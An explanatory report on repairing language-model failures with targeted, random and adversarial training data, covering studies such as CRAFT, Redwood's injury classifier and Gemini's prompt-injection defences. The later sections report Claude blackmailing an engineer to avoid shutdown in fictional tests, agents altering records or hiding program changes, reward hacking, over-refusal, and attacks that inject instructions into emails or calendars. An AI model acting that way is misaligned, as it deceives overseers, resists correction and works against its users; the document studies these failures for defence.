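OpenAI continued the repair after October. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published in May 2026, describes further training for conversations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. On internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. More training data could not have been enough when the warning signs were in an earlier conversation, because the model had no access to them, so OpenAI also gave it short, temporary notes about earlier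 signs of serious risk.

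## Comparing failure-targeted data with random data of the same amount

Neither OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT nor the SwS experiment with 40,000 generated mathematics problems had a random control, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from targeting failures. New training data can help a model however it was chosen. For example, a weaker model trained on finance questions and answers written by a strong model gets practice with financial vocabulary, and learns how long a good answer is and how to set out a calculation. It would learn these things from a randomly chosen batch too, so the benefit of targeting is only the improvement beyond what a random batch of the same size gives.

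The advantage also depends on where the random data comes from. A developer repairing a model's COBOL could compare new COBOL examples with random code in all languages, but this only tests whether COBOL data helps, which it very probably does. Comparing examples built around the model's COBOL failures with random COBOL examples is a harder test, because it shows whether studying the failures was worth the effort. The experiment on rare grammar used the easier test, since nobody had written its random text to include the target constructions. Most of the studies below use the harder test, and many of their gains are small.

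### How much random data achieves

Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* (2026), a report on a model for industrial purchasing, measures both the gain from random data and the advantage of targeting. The experiment used a small, 2-billion-parameter model that had already trained on industrial documents. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote about 113,000 usable questions based on 400,000 of those documents. The small model answered each question at least eight times, and Qwen3.7-Max graded the answers. About 30% of the questions counted as weaknesses, meaning that the average grade was low and the main fault was a factual error.

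Alibaba then trained three versions from the same starting point on the same number of tokens. The first received only more documents, the second also received 25,000 of the weakness questions with correct answers, and the third received 25,000 questions drawn at random from the whole pool. Alibaba tested all three on 5,000 new questions.

| Extra training data | Average log-probability of the correct answer | Average grade (0 to 5) |
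|---|---|---|
| Documents only | −1.8189 | 2.159 |
| Documents and random questions | −1.7417 | 2.206 |
| Documents and targeted questions | −1.7304 | 2.217 |

Adding targeted questions raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.0885 per token over documents alone. Random questions raised it by 0.0772, or 87% as much, so most of the gain came from adding questions rather than from targeting them. Targeting added the remaining 0.0113, making each token of the correct answer about 1.1% more probable. When Qwen3.7-Max compared the two versions' answers, the targeted version won 51.6% of the time.

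With 5,000 questions, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so 51.6% is slightly further above 50% than chance in the selection of questions would usually produce. But Alibaba trained each version only once, and a different random seed could easily change a result this small.

The design may also understate the benefit of targeting. About 30% of the random questions were probably weaknesses too, and Alibaba estimates that the two sets shared about a fifth of their questions. The test probably also covered all kinds of questions, because the documents-only version's average grade was close to the 2.17 average for the whole pool. If targeting helped only on the weak 30%, its advantage there would be about 0.04, more than three times its overall advantage. Finally, every question came from a document the model had already read, so the experiment tested whether targeting helps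 a model recall facts, not whether it supplies missing ones.

*TableDreamer* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found a larger advantage on tasks about tables, such as answering a question or checking a claim. GPT-4o wrote the tables and tasks, Llama 3.1 8B attempted the tasks, and a judge graded each answer from 1 to 5. The method kept the tasks that scored below 3 and used them as starting points for the next round of generation.

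Training on the 27,000 tasks that the method kept raised Llama's average over ten benchmarks from 49.1% to 60.7%. When Zheng and colleagues skipped the selection and trained on all 34,000 generated tasks, the average rose to 56.3%. Training without selection therefore produced about 62% of the gain, and selection added the other 4.4 points with fewer examples.

The two sets differ in size, so this is not a proper random control. A random 27,000 of the 34,000 tasks would have made a fairer comparison. Part of the 4.4 points is also doubtful. On the two benchmarks that involve checking claims, the full method scored 60.4% and the version without selection 51.7%. But Zheng and colleagues tested eight versions with something removed, including those missing one type of table, and all of them scored between 49.5% and 54.3% on these benchmarks. Either every component was essential to checking claims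 or the full version scored well by chance. Without those two benchmarks, the advantage of selection is about 3.4 points.

The lowest benchmark score, for questions about tables with several levels of headings, doubled from 11.4% to 22.9%. Zheng and colleagues don't give this score for the unselected data, so it is unclear whether selection helped with these questions.

### CRAFT's diagnosis by grading criteria

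The most thorough comparison with random data comes from Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data. Their method uses *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a good answer must meet. A rubric for a finance question might require the answer to pick the right line of a cash-flow statement before calculating a ratio. EvalTree sorts whole questions by skill, but a model can fail a question by missing any one of several requirements. CRAFT sorts the criteria instead:

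1. A language model describes the skill behind each criterion. The finance and legal rubrics contain 20,443 criteria for 1,161 questions, or about 18 per question.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar skills, and a language model merges the groups into broader ones, which produces a tree.
3. The model under test answers every question, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. A search from the top of the tree picks groups that have more than 30 criteria and a very low pass rate. It relaxes the pass-rate threshold until it has enough groups, and never picks two that overlap.
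5. A language model writes 40 new prompts for each group, and a teacher model answers them.

Gupta and colleagues trained four models in each domain on about 1,000 examples from CRAFT, from EvalTree or from a random control. For the control, they used randomly chosen questions from the same domain as seeds for new prompts. The teacher and training settings were the same in every case. They tested the models on 13 other benchmarks, six in finance and seven in law. The table gives the average score and the lowest score on any single benchmark, in per cent.

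| Domain and model | Average: random | Average: EvalTree | Average: CRAFT | Lowest: random | Lowest: EvalTree | Lowest: CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 12.9 |
| Finance, Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 21.8 | 21.0 | 12.7 |
| Finance, Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| Finance, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
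| Law, Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 25.4 |
| Law, Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Law, Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 23.8 | 15.8 | 24.2 |
| Law, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.7 |

CRAFT has the highest average in seven of the eight settings and trails EvalTree by 0.6 points in the eighth. It beats random data in all eight, by 3.1 points on average, although four of those gains are only between 0.3 and 1.4 points. EvalTree beats random data in only five settings, and by an average of 0.7 points over all eight, so targeting with a coarse diagnosis helped little here.

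In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues took all the weak groups from a single level of the tree instead of using the search to choose the level. For Llama in law, the average fell from 50.3% to 43.6% with one level and 40.1% with another. Both are below the 46.9% reached with random data in the main comparison, so targeting weak groups at the wrong level of detail may work worse than choosing data at random.

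The smaller gains could be noise. Gupta and colleagues sampled answers from each trained model several times, but this doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The full method's average for Qwen3-4B in law is 53.0% in the main comparison and 50.4% in the second experiment. This 2.6-point difference is about three times the standard deviation from repeated sampling, and almost as large as CRAFT's average advantage over random data.

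### What happened to CRAFT's lowest scores

Gupta and colleagues discuss the averages, but their tables also show the lowest benchmark score in each setting. Compared with random data, CRAFT raised this score in four settings and lowered it in the other four. In finance, CRAFT raised every average, but the lowest score rose for Qwen3-4B and Gemma and fell for Qwen3-8B and Llama.

Qwen3-8B had the largest fall on FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, from 21.8% to 12.7%. It also lost 12.3 points on TAT-QA, a test of calculations from tables and text. It gained 10.3 points on judging the sentiment of financial text, 7.8 on judging the direction of monetary policy and 6.0 on classifying environmental and social topics. Its average rose by one point, although it became much worse at calculation and much better at classification. A developer who required a minimum score on questions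 about filings would have chosen the random data.

In each setting, the same benchmark had the lowest score under all three methods, so these changes don't come from a switch between benchmarks. Some of the changes are too small to matter, such as the fall from 35.6% to 35.4% for Qwen3-8B in law. FinanceBench scores are also noisy because they depend on long excerpts and a judge's grading.

A more basic reason for caution is that the benchmarks are not the weak areas CRAFT diagnosed. Gupta and colleagues deliberately chose tests with different formats, such as multiple choice, to see whether the training carried over to other tasks. A low FinanceBench score therefore doesn't mean that the repair failed in the areas it targeted. The paper doesn't report how often the retrained models meet the criteria they used to fail, which is the result a developer would most want to see. The tables also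 leave out the scores before training, so readers can't tell whether the Qwen3-8B model got worse at FinanceBench or only improved less.

### Choosing the right areas or just fewer areas

Random data can also differ from targeted data in ways besides the choice of skills. CRAFT concentrates its prompts on a limited number of skills and gives the generator a description of each, while the random control spreads its prompts over the whole domain without descriptions. CRAFT's advantage could come from this concentration and the descriptions rather than from choosing the weak skills.

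Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, designed a control for this problem. They studied image models that trace the outlines of camouflaged animals, so their result is only suggestive for language models. They sorted real images into 75 clusters and generated 1,000 training images, with more for the clusters where the model was least certain. A second program could easily tell this training set from a random one. They then shuffled the uncertainty scores among the clusters, which kept the allocation just as uneven but no longer matched it to the model's uncertainty. The second program could still tell the resulting set from a random one, so it was detecting the uneven allocation and not whether the images targeted the clusters where the model was least certain.

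Targeting didn't noticeably help the image models either. Over eight training runs each, it beat random allocation by 0.0024 on a score from 0 to 1, well below the 0.0069 that Dobhal and Singh required to count a difference as real. When they allocated images by each cluster's true error on the test, which no developer could know in advance, the advantage over random was 0.0008. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a difference of 0.0197 from a method they expected to be worse, but it can't rule out small benefits.

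A developer using a method like CRAFT could add the same control with little extra work. If the targeted version has 40 prompts for each of 25 weak skills, the shuffled version would have 40 prompts, written with the same instructions, for each of 25 randomly chosen skills. The targeted version would have to outperform the shuffled one to show that finding the weak skills helped.

### Why the hardest examples are a poor choice

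A simple way to target failures is to train on the examples that are hardest for the model. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested this with five measures of difficulty, such as the model's loss on an example or how much its confidence varies during training. They fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 1% to 75% of the data for three sets of common-sense questions. Random selection was consistently competitive with selection by difficulty and often did best.

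They explain this by *coverage*, the extent to which a selection represents all the data. To measure it, they clustered the full dataset and compared each cluster's share of the selection with its share of the whole:

P(j) = share of all examples in cluster j

Q(j) = share of selected examples in cluster j

divergence = ½ × sum of P(j) × log(P(j)/M(j)) + ½ × sum of Q(j) × log(Q(j)/M(j))

M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is zero if every cluster has the same share in both. Random selection always had the lowest divergence, and across methods and amounts of data, the correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90. These correlations overstate the evidence for coverage because they combine small and large selections. A larger selection resembles the full data more closely and also trains a better model. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not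 shown that coverage causes the higher accuracy.

They also selected directly for coverage, by grouping the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one example from each. On the common-sense questions, this did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied training set, it did better than random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. The differences ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 3.8.

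When the training set was small, training on the hardest examples worked much worse than training on random ones. The model scored 11.5% on a set of reasoning problems and 6.5% on a programming test when trained on the 500 Tülu examples with the highest loss, compared with 47.4% and 30.8% when trained on 500 random examples.

Repair differs in that the developer wants to change one area rather than represent everything. But the developer can do both by using failures to choose the area and then covering that area as broadly as possible. Pandia and colleagues also tried choosing the hardest example from each cluster, which did no better than choosing a random one and did worse when the selection was small. This suggests that difficulty is a poor guide for choosing examples within an area too, although nobody has tested this on diagnosed weak areas.

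### Why the advantage shrinks with more data

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied how the advantage over random data changes with the amount of data. The methods they compared start from a small set of examples of a target task and search a large pool for similar ones. The target was a whole task, such as mathematics word problems, rather than a set of observed failures. They trained Llama 2 7B on 500 to 10,000 selected examples, with three seeds, and compared the results with those from random selections of the same size.

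With the smallest amounts of data, random selection often did worse than targeting, but as the amount grew it often matched or beat many of the targeted methods. The most reliable measure of similarity was whether two examples would change the model's parameters in the same direction. The best way to select small amounts was to take the closest match to each target example in turn from the pool. A method that took the closest matches overall did consistently worse on three of the five tasks, perhaps because its selections resembled only some of the target examples and variety matters even when the target is narrow.

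These patterns were weaker with a second pool of data, where no selection method was best at a given size. In some cases, even the strongest methods did not improve on the untrained model.

Nayak and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the advantage in terms of loss:

loss with random data − loss with the closest possible selection ≤ C × (terms that shrink as the selection grows + distance from pool to target + distance from closest selection to target)

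C is a constant. A larger random sample resembles the pool more closely, so the shrinking terms approach zero, but the distance from pool to target stays the same. If the pool contains little that resembles the target, targeting could therefore keep an advantage under this limit however much random data the developer adds.

The formula is only a limited explanation of the observed decline. Its main shrinking term is proportional to B^(−1/d), where B is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions used to represent them. In the experiments d was 8,192, so increasing B from 500 to 10,000 would reduce this term by less than 0.1%. The observed decline was much faster, possibly because the data varies in far fewer dimensions. The proof also assumes a simpler loss than a language model's.

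The advantage doesn't always decline smoothly. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) found this in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, using small classifiers that judge whether a news article is positive, negative or neutral about a person or organisation. In their Slovenian data, only 1.2% of the test cases are negative. They built up the training set either at random or by taking the classes in turn, which added the rare ones early. They measured performance with macro-F1, which counts each class equally and so gives the rare class far more weight than accuracy does.

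| Share of the training data used | Which order scored higher |
|---|---|
| 1% | Rare classes first, by 6.27 points |
| 2% | Random, by 5.24 points |
| 5% | Rare classes first, by 7.51 points |
| 10% to 40% | Random |

Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that putting rare classes first helps when the training set would otherwise contain almost none of them, but then delays the broad mix of examples that the model needs next. The reversal at 2% is probably noise, because they trained one model for each of three divisions of the data, and even models trained on identical complete sets differed by 3.32 points. The experiment also used labels that were already known. A developer collecting new data would first have to find the negative articles, so the advantage for the same effort would be smaller.

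### When targeting is likely to win

The evidence for targeting is strongest when the weak area is rare in the available data. If one example in a thousand concerns the area, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one such example, while a targeted set can consist entirely of them. In the grammar experiment, targeted data had a clear advantage over random text for eight of nine rare constructions. The experiment used one small model, so the advantage remains a conjecture for large models and less sharply defined skills. Alibaba's small advantage from targeting is consistent with that conjecture, since the facts in question were already in the training documents.

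Targeting also helps more when the budget is small. Nayak and colleagues showed this for selecting existing examples, though not consistently across pools. It is a conjecture for data generated from a model's failures, because CRAFT, *IndustryLLM* and *TableDreamer* did not compare targeted data with random data at several budgets. CRAFT had a larger advantage over random data with 1,000 examples than Alibaba had with 25,000, but the two experiments differ in almost every other way.

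Gupta and colleagues found that a more precise diagnosis can raise average scores, though the gain may be due to luck in training. They did not report results for the diagnosed areas, so the idea that it helps more there is a conjecture. Knowing precisely where a model fails may not be enough. Dobhal and Singh saw no benefit from knowing the true error of every cluster, whereas CRAFT's criteria also describe what was missing from the answer.

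The importance of reliable grading is mostly conjecture. Gupta and colleagues note that CRAFT depends on a judge that applies the criteria consistently, but they did not test it with a worse judge. Llama learned less when it graded its own answers, which suggests that grading matters, but that experiment had no control group trained on random data.

When a model fails few questions, grader errors can make up most of its reported failures. Suppose a grader misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model fails half of 1,000 questions, the grader will report 500 failures, of which 450 are real. If the model fails only 5% of them, the grader will report 140 failures, of which 45 are real and 95 are questions the model answered correctly. Most of the targeted data will then cover things the model can already do. A developer with a strong model therefore needs a more accurate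 grader, or has to check the reported failures by hand before generating data from them.

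## Training on failures found by people trying to break the model

The repairs described so far aim to make failures rarer in ordinary use. Some systems need a higher standard, because someone may deliberately search for the one input that still makes them fail. In *adversarial training*, people or programs search for inputs on which a model fails, the developer trains the model on what they find, and the search starts again on the retrained model. The goal is to

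minimise over θ, maximise over all inputs x: L(θ, x)

where L(θ, x) is the loss on input x of a model with parameters θ. Group-robust training has the same form, but its maximum covers a short list of groups, and the algorithm can measure the loss on each one. Nobody can measure the loss on every possible input, so adversarial training has to use the worst inputs that the searchers happen to find.

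People trying to break a model also adapt to each repair. If a repair removes 90% of the model's failures, ordinary users will see a tenth as many, and someone trying inputs at random will need about ten times as long to find one. But someone who works out what the remaining failures have in common may find one as quickly as before. The rule of three does not apply to this kind of search, because it holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs.

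### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to reach this standard at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, had to block every sentence the first one wrote that introduced an injury to a character. Injuries stood in for catastrophes that a real system must never cause, and people could recognise injuries without special training.

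The researchers first trained the classifier on ordinary examples from fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. Other people labelled the results.

| Round | Source of the examples | Training examples | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier rated as safe | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3 paraphrased examples from the first round | 12,514 | 21% |
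| 3 | Contractors rewrote stories using a tool that suggested changes of wording | 4,904 | 62% |

Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers, adding one more round of examples each time. They removed as many ordinary examples as they added, so every classifier trained on 166,210 examples and the first serves as a control for the amount of data. The table compares the first classifier with the last and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

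| | Ordinary examples only | With all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| Injuries missed on ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training made failures harder to find, but finding one still took only 26 minutes. If each further campaign doubled that time again, the developer would need about twelve more campaigns before finding one failure took a person a working year.

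The test on ordinary data was too small to detect even a large improvement. A classifier with half the true failure rate would miss about one injury instead of two, a difference that chance alone could produce. The classifiers in between missed three and two injuries.

Most of the reliability on ordinary data came from a strict threshold, which blocked any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% probability of injury. The threshold also blocked about a quarter of the harmless test sentences, but people rated the surviving continuations almost as highly as unfiltered ones. A story writer can always try another sentence, but a system that has to answer a particular question may not be able to discard so many answers.

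### The team's reassessment

The Redwood team later decided that its first public account of the project had been too positive. The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random samples, and severe failures remained. One researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character dies violently but to which the classifier gave a 0.10% probability of injury.

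The classifier had also failed to fit its adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it rated more than 99% of the held-out examples from the third round as safe, although most of them contained injuries. It could still block some of them at the strict threshold, where even a low predicted probability of injury is enough.

The researchers suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. A classifier can learn to flag a contractor's typical phrasing without getting any better at detecting injuries. The doubled search times don't rule this out, because the training data included examples from searches both with and without the tool.

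They proposed several changes:

- **Collect the most severe failures.** The contractors' instructions were to get the lowest possible score for a sentence that still contained an injury, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. The team suggested rewarding severity instead.
- **Retrain often.** The team had updated the classifier only once during the third round, and many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it. Frequent retraining on small batches could have blocked each tactic and forced them to find others. Eventually, only attacks that looked like ordinary stories would have worked.
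- **Use a larger model, or a different task.** The team expected a larger classifier to do better, since a small one can't learn much from a few thousand varied examples. But it thought this would reveal little about how to align powerful systems, and preferred a task on which only a capable model can fail. For example, it could train the story writer itself and count only vividly described injuries, which a very weak model would rarely manage to write.

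The team did not consider the project a clear negative result, because poor training choices could explain the weak results. It concluded that developers shouldn't expect to reach high robustness easily on difficult tasks, but that a better-run project on a more manageable task might still succeed.

### Twenty rounds of human attacks

Other researchers had already studied frequent retraining under the name *dynamic adversarial data collection*. People write examples that fool the current model but other people can answer, and the developer updates the model after each round. An early version, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), collected three rounds of 1,000 adversarial examples, and 3,000 ordinary ones for comparison, to improve a detector of offensive messages. The adversarial messages contained fewer words from a list of offensive terms than the ordinary ones, and recognising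 them as offensive took more understanding.

The dataset Adversarial NLI and the platform Dynabench used the same approach for tests of language understanding. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies had shown one to three rounds could correct some errors, but the improvement did not always extend beyond adversarial test questions.

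Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds of data collection. The model's task was to judge whether a sentence follows from a paragraph, and they used only ten paragraphs so that the model could improve quickly. In each round, they collected 550 sentences in each of three ways. Some people wrote sentences without seeing a model, some tried to fool a model that never changed, and some tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. People in the last two groups earned a bonus each time they fooled the model and other people confirmed the label.

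The test had about 980 questions that experts had written without a model. After four rounds, ordinary data gave the highest accuracy. Its benefit then levelled off, and by the end the dynamic data was clearly ahead. The model trained on dynamic data reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

This supports the Redwood team's view that it retrained too rarely, although the two projects differed in their tasks and round sizes. Each dynamic example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged this worthwhile because more ordinary data had almost stopped helping. The dynamic data also helped a different, stronger model, which scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary data and 85.8% after training on the dynamic data, making 16% fewer errors.

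The gains did not extend to other texts. On two outside test sets, all three final models did about as well as the starting model. Even 700 examples per paragraph taught the models mostly about those ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues also report accuracy only over the whole test, so their results don't show whether the models improved on the kind of question they handled worst.

### Kinds of failure absent from training

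A developer can test how well adversarial training generalizes to new attacks by leaving some kinds of attack out of it. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) did this with a spam filter based on BERT, a small, older language model, by retraining it on spam messages altered in only one way. On five other alterations of the same general type, the filter's accuracy was within 2.3 percentage points of that of a filter trained on every kind, a gap small enough that it could be noise with 300 test messages. On a quite different type of alteration, the retraining raised accuracy from 41.3% to 79.7%, but the filter trained on every kind scored 19.8 points higher.

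The training in *reWordBench* (2025) involved no attacker at all. The researchers studied reward models, which provide the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They had another model paraphrase the training responses, then penalised the reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

loss = (score − correct score)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

They tested how often the reward model scored the better of two responses higher, before and after changing the text in many ways, such as adding typos. Most of these changes were not paraphrases.

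| Type of request | Unaltered: standard | Unaltered: with penalty | Altered: standard | Altered: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases helped with other alterations, and the lowest score on altered text rose by 3.6 points. The paper's main measure, the drop in accuracy caused by altering the text, shrank in all four categories. But in the safety category, accuracy fell on both kinds of text, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on unaltered text. Developers should therefore check accuracy itself as well as the drop.

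Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained one model to attack a reward model. The attacker earned a high reward for a response that the target rated highly and a second reward model rated very low. Some targets gave high scores to responses with no punctuation, or with random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 of these failures to the training data, each as the worse response in a pair, then retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again.

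After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, but this shows only that one search method had stopped finding failures. Developers could also train a language model against the new reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. This is stronger evidence because such training is also a search for responses that score too highly, and a different search from the one that produced the added examples.

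### Attackers who adapt to the retrained model

Testing a retrained model on old attacks can make it look much safer than it is. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a clear case. An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction that an outsider places in material a model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. For Gemini 2.5, the developers generated thousands of successful attacks on simulated conversations and trained the model to carry out the user's request instead. The training included attacks involving an email tool but none involving a calendar tool.

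They then compared Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0. The first row of the table shows results on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. For the other rows, three automated methods searched for new attacks on each model.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.0 | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 92% | 18% |
| Email, method A | 99.8% | 53.6% |
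| Email, method B | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, method C | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, method A | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, method B | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, method C | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate across the six new searches fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and the best method against the calendar tool still worked 94.6% of the time. The old attacks also involved tools absent from training, so the repair failed against the combination of a new tool and a fresh search, not against new tools alone.

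The two models differ in much more than adversarial training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The developers think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made some attacks more effective, which would hide part of the benefit. But the training used the same three search methods as the test, and an unfamiliar method might succeed more often.

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the more trusted instruction when two conflict. For example, a user should not be able to override a rule set by the developer. At each training step, an attacking model tried messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them based on the results. A short program graded each response, so GPT-5-Mini could not earn a reward by persuading a judge. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, to prevent the model from learning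 to refuse everything.

Average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The lowest score on 12 benchmarks drawn from other sources, a rough indication of the worst case, rose from 76% to 86%. It went no higher because performance on conflicts between the system's instructions and the developer's did not improve.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). This is good evidence that the repair works against new attackers, but the tasks were of the same types as in training. The study also had no control model trained on the same tasks with a fixed set of attacks, so the benefit of adapting the attacks during training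 is unknown.

The retrained model also remained breakable. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. Developers can judge each repair by how much more effort it forces an attacker to spend.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured this mainly on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters. To keep the attacker's success rate constant, the two sides' computing costs have to grow roughly as

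attacker's compute ∝ (defender's compute)^s

The exponent s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, a developer who spent four times as much on adversarial training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much.

Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to learn, as the Redwood team had expected, and often generalised better to new kinds of attack, but they took more compute to reach the same robustness. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack, though this extrapolates well beyond the models they tested.

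### Training on reasons instead of similar cases

The choice of training examples may matter as much as the number of attacks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer, had found by placing models in fictional dilemmas. In some of these tests, Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes this mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training data, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the tests gave Claude tools and let it act on its own.

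They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it usually also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
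| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right behaviour helped only a little, but adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. The advice conversations matched the best result with a small fraction of the data, even though the model in them never faced a dilemma itself or used a tool. Quality also mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles.

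Training on similar dilemmas did not improve results on a separate assessment of other kinds of misbehaviour, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas before its release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In very different situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the experiments. Training close to the test had removed the known failure but left related ones, and it had made the test less useful for detecting them.

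These results come from one company's tests of its own models, and a rate of 1% on prepared scenarios doesn't show how long a determined searcher would need to find a failure. Anthropic has since reported on a search through a wider range of simulated workplaces. The search found four other kinds of failure, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program, which a developer would have missed by repeating only the blackmail tests.

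## Keeping a repair from damaging other abilities

A repair can succeed in the weak area and still damage the model elsewhere. The new training may overwrite abilities the model already had, which researchers call *forgetting*. Data for one group may make the model worse on another group, which is *negative transfer*. The model may also apply the correction where it doesn't belong, which is *over-correction*. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may start refusing harmless ones too.

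### Forgetting

A small amount of training can cause a lot of forgetting. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. They used *LoRA*, a popular method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, which in this case numbered less than 0.5% of the originals. Over five such tasks, the models' average score on six general benchmarks fell by 15.4 points. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below where the smallest, with 1.5 billion, had started.

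The average drop in accuracy across other tasks can be much smaller than the worst drop on a single task. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to recognise the position a text takes on an issue, then tested it on four unrelated tasks. They varied the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update. The table shows changes in accuracy, in points, averaged over two runs.

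| Learning rate (millionths) | New task | Other tasks, average | Other tasks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| 1 | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 |
| 3 | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 |
| 10 | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 |

At a learning rate of one millionth, the average gain was 10.5 points and the average loss was 2, but one task lost almost 10 points, which a developer who looked only at the averages would miss.

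Even an unchanged score can hide losses. After a short round of medical training, a larger Qwen3 model got 3.56% of the questions on the other tasks newly wrong and 3.61% newly right. Some of these changes may come from guessing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates the share of multiple-choice questions that go from right to wrong by luck as

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

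where k is the number of options. With four options and 60% accuracy both times, this is 5.3%. The formula assumes that the model guesses afresh each time. A lightly retrained model will often repeat its old guess, so the true share is probably lower.

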